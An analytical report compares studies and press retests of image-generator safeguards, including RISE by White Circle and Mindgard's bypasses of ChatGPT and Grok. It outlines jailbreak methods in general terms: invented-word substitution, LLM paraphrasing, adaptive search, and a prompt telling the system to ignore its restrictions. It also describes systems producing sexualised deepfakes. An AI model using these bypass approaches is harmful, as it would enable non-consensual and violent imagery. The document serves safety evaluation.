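The team then ran five rewording attacks, including SneakyPrompt, against each filter. The banned-word list was vulnerable to an attack that replaces forbidden words with invented ones. The classifier that reads the prompt handled that attack better, because it compares meanings, but it was more vulnerable to attacks that used a language model to paraphrase the request in ordinary prose. All the attacks did better against the image classifiers, and some still got past all four filters combined. Since the image model was the same throughout, this is strong evidence that a filter's score on plain prompts poorly predicts its performance on reworded ones,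 and that the best filter depends on the attack.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Put side by side, the studies seem to offer a league table of image systems:

| Study and system | Date | Content | Judge | What counts as an attempt | Plain wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with gpt-image-1 | Tested November 2025 | Political pictures of real people | People | Each prompt, with follow-up messages allowed | 0% | 86%, 68% and 76% |
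| Xie and colleagues: DALL·E 3 | Published July 2026 | Material not safe for work | Not stated with the figure | Not stated with the figure | 0% | Over 50% |
| Ma and colleagues: Nano Banana Pro | Published January 2026 | Nudity, violence, hate | Grok 4 Fast | Each prompt, one try | Not tested on the same requests | 3% or 28%, depending on the attack |
| Ma and colleagues: Seedream 4.5 | Published January 2026 | Nudity, violence, hate | Grok 4 Fast | Each prompt, one try | Not tested on the same requests | 14% or 38%, depending on the attack |
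| Zhang and colleagues: eight downloadable models, no filters | Published 2026 | 14 categories | Small specialised model | Each prompt, worse of two pictures | 77% to 92% | Not tested without filters |

The two studies tested the models too differently to show that Nano Banana Pro is three times as safe as GPT-4o. The political study used an attack tuned to each chat model, allowed follow-up messages and covered only one kind of content, while the January evaluation used ready-made prompts, allowed a single try and covered three other kinds. When Nano Banana Pro received the political prompts, it produced a picture for 85% of the reworded ones, about the same as GPT-4o.

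That product alone has rates for reworded prompts of 3%, 28% and 85% across two studies. The most informative comparisons are within a single study, where the researchers changed only one thing.

None of the studies measured how often people obtain forbidden pictures in ordinary use. The researchers chose or wrote the requests, and in some cases kept only those that suited the experiment. With an 86% success rate, people could be making thousands of forbidden political pictures a day or almost none, depending on how many people outside the laboratory use the method.

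The rates also go out of date quickly. Choi and colleagues checked that their attack still worked on 25 November 2025, 13 days after the date they give for the models in their main tests, and reported it to OpenAI and Google before publication. OpenAI later replaced gpt-image-1 with version 1.5, and the researchers acknowledge that newer systems may behave differently. Running the original 240 rewordings on a current system would show only whether those prompts still work. Because the method matched the degree of disguise to each chat model, a tester would have to tune the attack again for the new system to find out whether OpenAI has fixed the underlying weakness.

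## A human-checked search for failures in successive model versions

In September 2026 the AI security company White Circle published RISE, a study that searched for weaknesses in each image system separately. It covered OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 (the model behind Images 2.0) and Google's Nano Banana 2. White Circle later tested two newer models and reported that both did worse than the versions they replaced.

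In RISE, one language model writes requests, another scores the resulting pictures, and a program uses the scores to decide which general approaches to develop further. Kharlapenko and colleagues, who built RISE, chose explicit female nudity as their main measure because the products they tested consistently prohibit it, and people agree about it more often than about violence or hate. They used written prompts, so their results don't show how easily someone could alter a photograph of a real person.

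### Checking the judges against people

An automated search needs an automated judge, because people can't review every picture while it runs. If the judge is poor, the search gets better at exploiting the judge's errors instead of finding forbidden pictures. The White Circle team therefore labelled about 1,300 images by hand as explicit, borderline, or little or no violation. Only explicit images counted as successes. They then compared several judges' verdicts with these labels.

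| Judge | DALL·E 3: recall | DALL·E 3: precision | Nano Banana 2: recall | Nano Banana 2: precision | GPT-Image-2: recall | GPT-Image-2: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8% | 67% | 5% | 17% | 24% | 71% |
| InternVL2 | 79% | 35% | 95% | 29% | 95% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 67% | 91% | 56% | 71% | 68% |

The researchers report in their text that NudeNet's recall on well-protected systems was 4–8%, but their table shows 24% for GPT-Image-2. In these small samples, NudeNet caught one of 22 explicit images from Nano Banana 2 and five of 21 from GPT-Image-2.

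On Leonardo.ai, an image service much easier to attack, NudeNet caught 55%. One likely reason is that a good output filter removes the easiest pictures to recognise, and those that get through are hard for other detectors too. A judge that works well on an unprotected model may therefore miss most of the failures of a protected product.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that can read images, did best overall. The team gave it written criteria and had it score each picture from 0 to 1, counting 0.7 or more as a violation. Between a third and almost half of the images it flagged were not violations. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut recall from 84% to 39% on a set of 582 labelled images.

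Newer models were not always better judges. At the same threshold of 0.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught only 30% of the explicit images in that set, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to judge about 40%.

Gemini's recall is probably lower in practice than these tests suggest, because the team deliberately labelled more of the pictures that Gemini had scored highly. Suppose a judge for cat pictures gives high scores to 100 images and low scores to 900. Cats appear in 60 of the high-scoring images and 18 of the low-scoring ones, so the judge's recall is 60 out of 78, or 77%. If people check all 100 high-scoring images but only 90 of the low-scoring ones, they will find about two of the 18 missed cats and estimate the recall at about 97%.

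The human labels also have weaknesses. All the labellers belonged to the White Circle team and worked without a detailed rubric or examples. Their agreement on nudity was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.46 and 0.57, compared with 0.84 among the annotators whom Choi and colleagues had trained for their political study. Much of the disagreement was over whether a picture was "explicit" or "borderline", which decides whether an attack counts as a success. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't mention hiding from the labellers which system had produced each picture, so expectations may have influenced some of the close calls.

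### Earlier attacks mostly fail

The team ran three earlier attack methods as their inventors had designed them, then rescored the results with the calibrated Gemini judge.

| Method | System attacked | Success by the original measure | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Downloadable model with a loose filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | Downloadable model with a loose filter | 73% of prompts | 6.7% of prompts |
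| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 52% of prompts | 0.3% of tries |

The last row exaggerates the fall, because the first rate is per prompt and the second is per try. RPG-RT's original judge counted 17 successful prompts out of 33, while the new one found three forbidden pictures in 990 tries. If the three came from different prompts, the rate per prompt was 9%, still far below 52%.

These methods learn from their judges' scores, and the results suggest they had learned to produce pictures that the judges wrongly flagged. When the researchers also used the calibrated judge for training, all three methods improved. Curiosity's success rate rose from 0% to 13% of images and FGPI's from 2.9% to 8.3%. On DALL·E 3, RPG-RT's rose from 0.3% to 1.7%.

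The success rates of Curiosity and FGPI fell to zero when the researchers made the moderation filter stricter. They had trained both methods against FLUX.2-klein, a downloadable image model, behind an OpenAI filter that blocked only content with a sexual score above 0.85. They then lowered the threshold to 0.05 and kept the image model the same. Training FGPI against the strict filter from the start was impractical, because 1,550 tries produced only three forbidden images to train it on, compared with 51 in 1,444 tries with the looser filter.

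Other published attacks did no better on commercial products. The team first tested its versions of SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt on the downloadable models for which their inventors had reported results. These versions succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, within a few percentage points of the published rates. On DALL·E 3, none of the three produced a picture that people confirmed as explicit. The team also tried 2,048 ready-made prompts from another project, DREAM. Gemini flagged 0.8% of them as successful on DALL·E 3, and none worked on GPT-Image-2.

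This partly supports the companies. Someone who copies a published attack is unlikely to get a nude picture from these products. The experiment with the stricter filter also shows that moderation alone can defeat an attack that works against a looser system, but it did not measure how many harmless requests that filter would block.

The support is partial because better safeguards don't explain the whole fall. FGPI's drop came entirely from changing the judge, so most of its reported successes on that test were not real. Some of the reproductions may also have been weaker than the originals. FGPI's inventors had released no usable code, and the prompts behind RPG-RT's published DALL·E 3 result were not public. White Circle was also comparing these methods with its own, which gave it less reason to make them work as well as possible.

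Some ready-made attacks still work on some products. In January 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that a quarter of the GenBreak prompts for nudity produced harmful pictures on Nano Banana Pro. White Circle does not report testing GenBreak, and Ma and colleagues used a different automatic judge, so the rate could be lower by White Circle's standard.

### Nudity rates on commercial products

RISE made 2,500 tries on each system while searching for weaknesses, then 1,500 more on each of the three main products, using the five approaches that had worked best. The rates are per prompt, and each prompt was tried three times.

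| System | During the search, confirmed by people | With the best approaches, flagged by Gemini | With the best approaches, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | Not run | Not run |

The main results are the confirmed rates in the last column, which describe an attacker who has already made 2,500 attempts to find weak points. GPT-Image-2 did best, with about one prompt in 30 succeeding against it. During the search, Leonardo.ai failed about 26 times as often as GPT-Image-2, which suggests that strong safeguards make a large difference even against an attacker who adapts.

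Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, reported these numbers less carefully, saying that OpenAI's image generators had produced explicit pictures in 13% of attempts. That figure applies only to DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three products, and is a share of prompts, not of individual attempts.

Without human review, White Circle would have reported a rate of 24% for DALL·E 3, but people confirmed only 55% of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes. The calibration set suggested a higher share, because Gemini had been right about 67% of individual pictures there, and a prompt with several flagged pictures should be even more likely to include a real violation. One plausible explanation is that RISE, like the older methods, found pictures that fooled its judge.

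Human reviewers apparently checked only the pictures that Gemini had flagged, so they could correct false alarms but not find explicit pictures that Gemini had missed. The real rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the confirmed ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. At three tries per prompt, 1,500 tries cover about 500 prompts, so GPT-Image-2's 3.3% is about 16 successes. If the prompts were independent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 5%, and Nano Banana 2's from 7% to 12%. The researchers' conclusion that GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the three to attack is therefore fairly secure, at least for nudity and this method.

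### Violence, hate, self-injury and suicide

The team also searched for four other kinds of forbidden picture. Gemini flagged too many images for people to check them all, so the researchers multiplied the share of successful prompts by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, for example:

54.9% × 0.38 ≈ 20.9%

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 | Labellers' agreement on DALL·E 3 images (Fleiss' kappa) |
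|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 0.38 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 0.37 |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 0.24 |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 0.34 |

People checked all the flagged pictures only for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The other rates are estimates, and the multiplication can make them too low. Gemini's precision is the chance that one flagged picture is a real violation, but a prompt may produce up to three flagged pictures. If Gemini flagged all three, and its mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one was real would be

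1 − (1 − 0.38)³ ≈ 76%

The 20.9% estimate assumes a 38% chance for every flagged prompt. If every flagged prompt had three flagged pictures, the rate would be about 42%, so the true rate could be well above the published estimate.

The labels are also less reliable than those for nudity. A red liquid may look like blood to one person and paint to another, and hate often depends on context. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, one person labelled 60 pictures from each run, and the precision was calculated from only 30 of them. On GPT-Image-2, the 60% precision for hate is consistent with 18 correct alarms out of 30. The true precision could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, which would put the success rate between 22% and 39%.

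Comparisons between products are even less reliable. For self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, prompts from the usual language model had produced too few violations, so the team used a different model to write them. The team also stopped the searches for hate and suicide on DALL·E 3 early, and made only 1,000 attempts per category on the newer products. The huge difference between DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2 on self-injury may reflect the change of language model as well as the safeguards.

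Even with these problems, the results show that a low rate for nudity doesn't imply a low rate for everything else. GPT-Image-2 had the best result for nudity, but its estimated rate for hate was about nine times its rate for nudity. In OpenAI's own test, Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for only 0.36% of hate prompts. The gap between the two tests' rates for hate is too large to come from counting three tries instead of one, but the definitions of hate may have been very different. OpenAI allows some hateful symbols in educational pictures, and White Circle has kept its criteria for hate private because of the risk of misuse, so outsiders can't check whether all the pictures it counted would break OpenAI's rules.

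### The newer versions

OpenAI and Google both released new image models after White Circle had finished its original tests. EURweb, relaying a report by Startup Fortune, gives the results of White Circle's follow-up on nudity:

| Company | Earlier version | Newer version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% | 2.2 times |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% | 2.4 times |

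An attacker would need about 30 prompts for one success on GPT-Image-2, about 13 on Flare, and five on Nano Banana 2.1. Flare still did better than DALL·E 3, which failed on 13.3% of prompts. By White Circle's measure, OpenAI's safeguards against nudity improved considerably after 2023, then lost part of that gain. The figures in the press don't include Sunburst, the other Images 2.5 model.

If White Circle tested each version on about 500 independent prompts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as OpenAI's in only about one in 500 comparisons, and one as large as Google's far less often. But RISE's prompts are not independent, because many come from the same few approaches and may succeed or fail together. If 500 of them gave only as much information as 150 independent prompts, OpenAI's gap would no longer be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09), though Google's still would be (p ≈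 0.007).

Repeated runs on the same system better show how much the results vary by chance. White Circle ran its search several times on FLUX.2-klein behind the strict filter, with Gemini as the judge. The rates ranged from 3.7% in one run to 5.6% in a longer one, a difference of about 1.5 times. The increases for the new products were larger than this, although results on a downloadable model may not show how much chance affects results on a commercial one.

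The size of the increases also depends on who judged the new pictures. The rates for the earlier versions are the human-confirmed ones from the original study. EURweb says the researchers used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could mean that people also confirmed the new pictures or that Gemini alone judged them. If Gemini alone judged them, the fair comparison would be with Gemini's own rates for the earlier versions.

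| Comparison | If people confirmed the new results | If Gemini alone judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 to 2.1 | 9.5% to 20.7% | 15.8% to 20.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 to Flare | 3.3% to 7.8% | 5.1% to 7.8% |

In the second case, the increases would be 1.3 and 1.5 times, no larger than the variation between runs on FLUX.2-klein. The published claim of a large decline in safety depends on people having checked the new pictures, which they probably did, since the follow-up compares its results with the confirmed rates.

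### Why OpenAI's test gave a different answer

Flare showed forbidden sexual pictures half as often as Images 2.0 in OpenAI's test, but it failed more than twice as often as GPT-Image-2 in White Circle's test.

| | OpenAI's test | White Circle's test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Sexual content | Explicit female nudity |
| Prompts | Same fixed list for each version | Found by a search that adapts |
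| Tries per prompt | Apparently one | Three |
| Judge | Automated grader | Gemini, then people in the original study |
| Earlier version | 2.07% | 3.3% |
| Flare | 1.04% | 7.8% |

The only failure counts that match OpenAI's percentages are two for Flare and four for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. If Flare's true failure rate on those prompts were 2.4 times that of Images 2.0, as in White Circle's test, and failures were independent, Flare would account for two or fewer of six total failures about 7% of the time. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough for OpenAI's test to rule out the decline that White Circle found.

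The number of tries explains part of the difference in level. With three tries per prompt, the share of individual pictures that succeed must be between a third of the published rate and the whole of it:

GPT-Image-2: 1.1% to 3.3% of pictures

Flare: 2.6% to 7.8% of pictures

The ranges overlap, so Flare could be the safer model per picture. That would require each prompt to get nearly the same result on all three tries with GPT-Image-2, and most successful prompts to work only once on Flare. Such a large change between versions is unlikely, but White Circle could rule it out by publishing the rates per picture.

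The two tests may also have run behind different safeguards. White Circle tested through the API, with GPT-Image-2 on the default moderation setting, which is stricter than the alternative. ChatGPT may add its own refusals, as it did with DALL·E 3. But weaker safeguards in the API would raise the failure rate of both versions. They would explain why Flare did worse than its predecessor only if the API's default protection became looser between versions, or if Flare depends more on ChatGPT's checks.

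Different definitions could reverse the ranking. OpenAI's category covers sexual content in general, while White Circle counted only explicit female nudity. A new version might produce fewer suggestive pictures but a greater number of explicit ones. OpenAI doesn't subdivide its sexual category, so its results can't show whether that happened.

The most plausible explanation is the difference between fixed and adaptive prompts. Suppose the owner of a system that forbids images of cats keeps a list of 200 difficult prompts. The old version fails on four. The new version fails on two, but it also draws cats from a kind of indirect description that did not work on the old one. If the list has no prompts of that kind, the new version will look safer. A search that tries many approaches may find the new weakness within a day and use it repeatedly. Both results would be correct, but only the search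 would show the owner what a determined user could do.

White Circle could gain some of the advantages of a fixed list by testing each version on the prompts that succeeded against the other. If Flare failed more often on both sets, it would be hard to attribute the difference to a better search the second time.

### Possible causes of the increase

White Circle suspects two causes, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, a Swiss news report. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, and developers may have put more effort into new capabilities than into protecting them. Watson notes that neither explanation has been proved. EURweb adds that the companies may have changed their content moderation.

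Li and colleagues found that some older rewordings passed GPT-Image-2's filters but rarely produced an unsafe picture. This fits the idea that capability causes the failures, since a newer model might understand more of the rewordings.

OpenAI's results don't suggest that Flare draws sexual content more readily in general. On the company's sexual prompts, Flare produced a safe picture 14.5% of the time, compared with 10.4% for Images 2.0, though the difference was not significant. If better understanding is the cause, it probably matters mainly for the indirect requests that RISE looks for and that a fixed list may lack.

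Looser filters could also explain the results. OpenAI's safeguards blocked 84.5% of the sexual prompts for Flare and 87.6% for Images 2.0, again without a significant difference. But Flare also produced more safe pictures, which left fewer requests to block.

The suggestion that developers neglected safety is the hardest to test from outside, because a company might spend more on safeguards than ever and still not keep up with a rapidly improving image model. Testing it would require internal evidence of the companies' priorities, such as how many people worked on the filters or whether managers released a model despite a known weakness.

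Part of the increase may have come from improvements in White Circle's search. The failure rates of two unrelated companies' products rose by almost the same factor, as one would expect if the search had improved. In the original study, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that approaches discovered on one system could give a later search on another a head start. If the team began its search on the new models with what it had learned from the old ones, it was better prepared to find failures. The press reports don't explain how the follow-up search began.

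White Circle also seems to have reused the original rates for the older models in this comparison instead of testing them again. In OpenAI's own tests, the failure rate for Images 2.0 was higher in September than in April. If Google and OpenAI had relaxed the filters on all their models in the meantime, new tests might have found that the older versions had also become easier to attack.

White Circle, an AI security firm, has a commercial interest in these findings because alarming results about the companies' safeguards are good publicity for it. Its founder, Denis Shilov, has called for governments to require independent testing, Infobae reports. The firm's commercial interest is a reason to check the work but not to dismiss it, since OpenAI and Google have just as strong an interest in favourable results. White Circle also published several facts that weaken its headline finding, including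 the rates before human review and the failure of older attacks.

The company plans to release its code, the downloadable test system, and its criteria for nudity, violence and self-injury, but it will not release the successful prompts or the unsafe pictures. Another team should therefore be able to repeat the search but not to check whether the pictures behind the 13.3% or the 7.8% were explicit. Agreement among White Circle's own labellers was moderate, so an independent review of even a few hundred of those pictures would be valuable.

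White Circle says it shared its results with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. According to Watson, neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered questions about the findings from the technology site Ars Technica. The companies may be able to narrow down the cause quickly from their records, which could show whether the successful requests got through because the new models have weaker filters, or whether the filters had also let such requests through to the old models, which could not draw them.

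## What happened in live products after companies announced fixes

When a company announces a fix to a live image system, outsiders can check that specific claim. In 2026, journalists and Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, did this several times with ChatGPT and with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They tried far fewer prompts than White Circle did in its search, but some tested within hours of the announcement.

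### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT

In the first case, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found a way round ChatGPT's safeguards on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February. The bypass took several steps and produced sexualised pictures of both invented and real people.

After OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, Mindgard altered the prompt and still got concerning pictures, according to *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes. In June, TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported that Mindgard could still make nude deepfakes of real people despite OpenAI's claimed fix.

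Neither report gives the date of Mindgard's retest. The retest showed that the fix was narrow, and if it took place after OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April, the weakness had probably also survived a change of image model. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI said it had "strong protections" to help keep convincing sexual and political deepfakes from reaching users.

The second case came in early May, soon after that release, when Mindgard studied a prompt that people were sharing online as a joke. The prompt didn't describe anything forbidden, but The Indian Express reports that many of the resulting pictures were highly sexualised. By changing the prompt slightly, the researchers also got graphic violence, including scenes of sexual abuse. Mindgard says it never asked for these subjects, though it did try, in the altered prompt, to get the system to ignore its restrictions.

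An ordinary rewording attack is meant to produce a particular picture, but this prompt produces unpredictable, disturbing ones. It is of little use to an attacker who wants a fake picture of a certain politician, but someone who copied the original joke could get a sexualised picture without wanting one.

Mindgard reported the finding to OpenAI in May. Malwarebytes says OpenAI had apparently not responded when Mindgard published its account in June. It says OpenAI did respond to questions from the BBC, which covered the story that month. OpenAI said it used several safeguards against such pictures. It also told news organisations that it had investigated the report and added protections against similar prompts.

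OpenAI attributed part of the problem to prompts that mentioned an uploaded picture when the user had not uploaded one. ChatGPT drew something anyway. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI was working on making ChatGPT ask for the missing picture instead.

This explains why ChatGPT started to draw, but not why the finished pictures reached the user. Innocent wording should not have helped a picture of a bloody crime scene get past the output filter. The filter may have missed the violence, treated the scene as permitted fiction, or failed to run properly. OpenAI's planned change would stop ChatGPT from drawing in one situation, but would not fix any weakness in the output filter.

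In July, Mindgard said that it had retested ChatGPT and that minor changes to the prompt still produced the same behaviour. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* suggests that OpenAI only added a simple classifier and did not change the underlying tendency. This is a guess about how the system works, because a sophisticated filter with a loose threshold could also explain why one wording failed and a similar one worked. Mindgard may also have retested before OpenAI finished the change for missing uploads.

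Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about their safeguards. It opens its July article by inviting readers who are about to launch an AI product to get in touch, and it lists the need for independent testing among its main conclusions. There is still good reason to believe the second bypass existed, because OpenAI investigated the report, described a cause and added protections. Readers depend much more heavily on Mindgard for the extent of the problem and for the claim that small changes still worked.

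### The same approach on Grok

Mindgard found on 11 June that its approach also worked on Grok. It wrote to xAI's safety address the next day and received an automated reply, then published the finding on 14 July. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that the company, which it calls SpaceXAI, did not respond to a request for comment.

Axios reviewed the prompt and tried it, but Grok repeatedly refused to make an image. Mindgard had given Axios a video of the bypass working the previous weekend, and said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts may be true. If the prompt worked on one try in ten, someone who tried it five times would see five refusals 59% of the time:

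0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

But the company could also have blocked the prompt after the weekend. Axios doesn't say how many times it tried, so the refusals it got are weak evidence of a fix.

Mindgard also found ChatGPT's pictures more realistic and degrading, and Grok's closer to horror films and glossy erotic magazines. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that different training pictures might be the reason. Mindgard does not say how many pictures it compared or how it chose them, and it judged their style itself. System instructions or filters could also have affected the style, so the comparison is poor evidence about what either company used for training.

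The same picture may also count as a failure on ChatGPT but be permitted on Grok. OpenAI's terms prohibit erotica, whereas Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports. xAI warns users in Grok's terms of service that its output may be sexual or violent. Some of the pictures Mindgard got from Grok may therefore have followed Grok's rules, even if they shocked the researchers.

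### Grok's restrictions on editing photographs

Grok had already been at the centre of a larger scandal in which users needed no special technique. Grok is built into X, Musk's social network, and from late December 2025 some users had it sexualise photographs that other people had posted. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* cites one researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours in early January, or about 160,000 in total.

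Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) reports that on 3 January, X promised strong action against illegal content. On 9 January, it limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January, it announced restrictions on what Grok would draw.

On 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

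These restrictions covered only some of the ways to reach Grok:

| Way of using Grok | What X announced | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| The public Grok account on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing; paying users only; blocking by location | Far fewer sexualised pictures in public posts |
| The Grok tab inside X | Blocking by location | Image generation still available on a free account |
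| The separate Grok website and app | Apparently none of these restrictions | Plain requests for revealing pictures still worked |

On the evening of the announcement, reporters used a free account on the separate app to make revealing pictures of a person in a bikini, according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses* (2026). The next day, Gizmodo asked the separate website for a picture of Musk in a bikini. The site produced it and would also remove the bikini.

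Musk had blamed the problem partly on users' requests and partly on "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts". Some users may well have disguised their requests, but reporters got these pictures by asking for them plainly, so adversarial prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

### Reuters' two rounds of tests

The most detailed retest is in Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They ran one round between 14 and 16 January and another on 27 and 28 January.

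| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised pictures produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |
| No such picture | 10 | 14 |

The reporters stated the harm openly instead of disguising their requests. They invented stories in which the people in the photographs were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, they had also told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

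A filter that checked the whole request would have had more reason to refuse these prompts than to refuse an ordinary request for a picture of someone in swimwear. The results suggest that Grok either ignored the information about consent or did not treat it as grounds for refusal. Leaving this information out would have made the requests even harder to flag.

Across both rounds, Grok failed to produce a sexualised picture 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer, returned a generic error message, or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Counting only the pictures would treat all 24 cases as successes for the safeguards, although some may have been technical faults.

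Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from chance, a change to the model or a change of policy. If nothing had changed and the prompts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 14 percentage points in about one comparison in ten. But the prompts were not fully independent, because a reporter sometimes followed a successful request with a more extreme one about the same person. The results are consistent with a modest improvement or none.

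The reporters also tried the same or nearly the same prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any pictures, which shows that companies could already block plain requests of this kind. xAI had apparently set its rules or safeguards differently.

The refusals don't show that the three rival systems would have resisted disguised requests. Mindgard found its first ChatGPT bypass on 1 January and reported it on 28 January, the last day of Reuters' tests. So ChatGPT could have refused every plain request from Reuters while still producing the same kind of picture for an attacker who asked indirectly. Choi and colleagues had seen that pattern with political pictures two months earlier.

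X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring use of its tools. Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images.

The Reuters results do not necessarily contradict X's announcement. X had promised to restrict editing through the Grok account, and Reuters found that this account was no longer producing as many pictures as before. The failures came from the Grok chatbot. X's promise to block pictures by location is harder to assess, because X did not list the places where it considered them illegal. One successful test was by a reporter based in London, but Reuters doesn't say whether that reporter used Grok inside X, where the block was supposed to apply.

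X's announcement promised less than the claim that it had "stopped Grok from undressing people" might suggest. The restriction reduced public abuse, which mattered because strangers could see the undressed images and pass them on. It did much less to stop people from making such images in private and sharing them elsewhere.

### What a retest can show

A single forbidden picture proves that a bypass existed on the day of the test. If the test took place after a company said it had solved the problem, the picture can also show that the fix did not cover every case. These reports are therefore useful even when the testers publish only a few pictures.

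Readers can conclude less from a retest in which the model refuses than from one in which it complies, because a prompt that is refused a few times may still succeed at a substantial rate, and the company may have blocked only the exact wording.

Reports of this kind rarely show how much harder a fix has made an attack. Suppose a tester tries five wordings that fail before finding one that makes the umbrella company's system draw an umbrella. The company then improves its filters, and the tester has to try 500 before finding one that works. A news report could accurately say both times that researchers had bypassed the safeguards, and only a report that counted the failures would show the improvement. Mindgard's claim that minor variations still worked suggests that its new search was easy, but Mindgard doesn't say how many it tried.

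Reuters counted failures, so its result is more informative than a single picture, but the 82% figure applies only to prompts its reporters wrote to explore how far Grok would go.

The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok-generated images and published its results in early January. Kapoor reports that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. About 2% appeared to show minors. A similar count from the public account after 14 January would measure the effect of X's restriction much better than a new set of test prompts, because it would sample what people actually make. It would, however, miss any pictures that users kept private.

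Old pictures can also make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. IBTimes UK reports that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge. Users may still have been able to make them, or the company may have left earlier ones online. Both would be serious, but only new pictures would show that the restrictions on generation had failed.

None of these cases shows whether a newer image model is less safe than the one before it. The testers changed their prompts between reports, and the companies may have changed their filters without announcing it. Mindgard's first ChatGPT case involved sexualised pictures of real people, while its second involved mainly violent and sexual scenes with invented people. News reports of failures may also increase after a release because more people are testing the model.

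### What the law asks of safeguards

Whether a fix that covers only one wording is illegal depends on the picture and the country. The EU has prohibited AI-generated non-consensual intimate content and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes as adding two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

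The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include this ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar prohibition.

The EU ban covers apps whose purpose is to undress people in pictures. Under the provisional agreement of May 2026, it also applied to companies that put a system on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent such pictures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). On the day the ban took effect, Kitson (*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026) described the requirement as adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection.

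The terms "reasonable" and "adequate" don't specify how many disguised requests a company's system must resist. The standard can hardly be perfection. TechCentral.ie reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested. If one bypass were enough to prove a breach, probably no large general-purpose image product could stay on the EU market.

A company whose system produces intimate pictures on plain request would have much more trouble defending its safeguards, especially if its competitors refuse the same requests. Cases where users deliberately bypass the safeguards are harder to judge. A regulator might reasonably ask how much effort the bypass took, whether the company had tested for that kind of attack, and what it did after learning of the weakness. Reports like Mindgard's give no failure rate, but they could help answer the last question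 because they record when the company was told.

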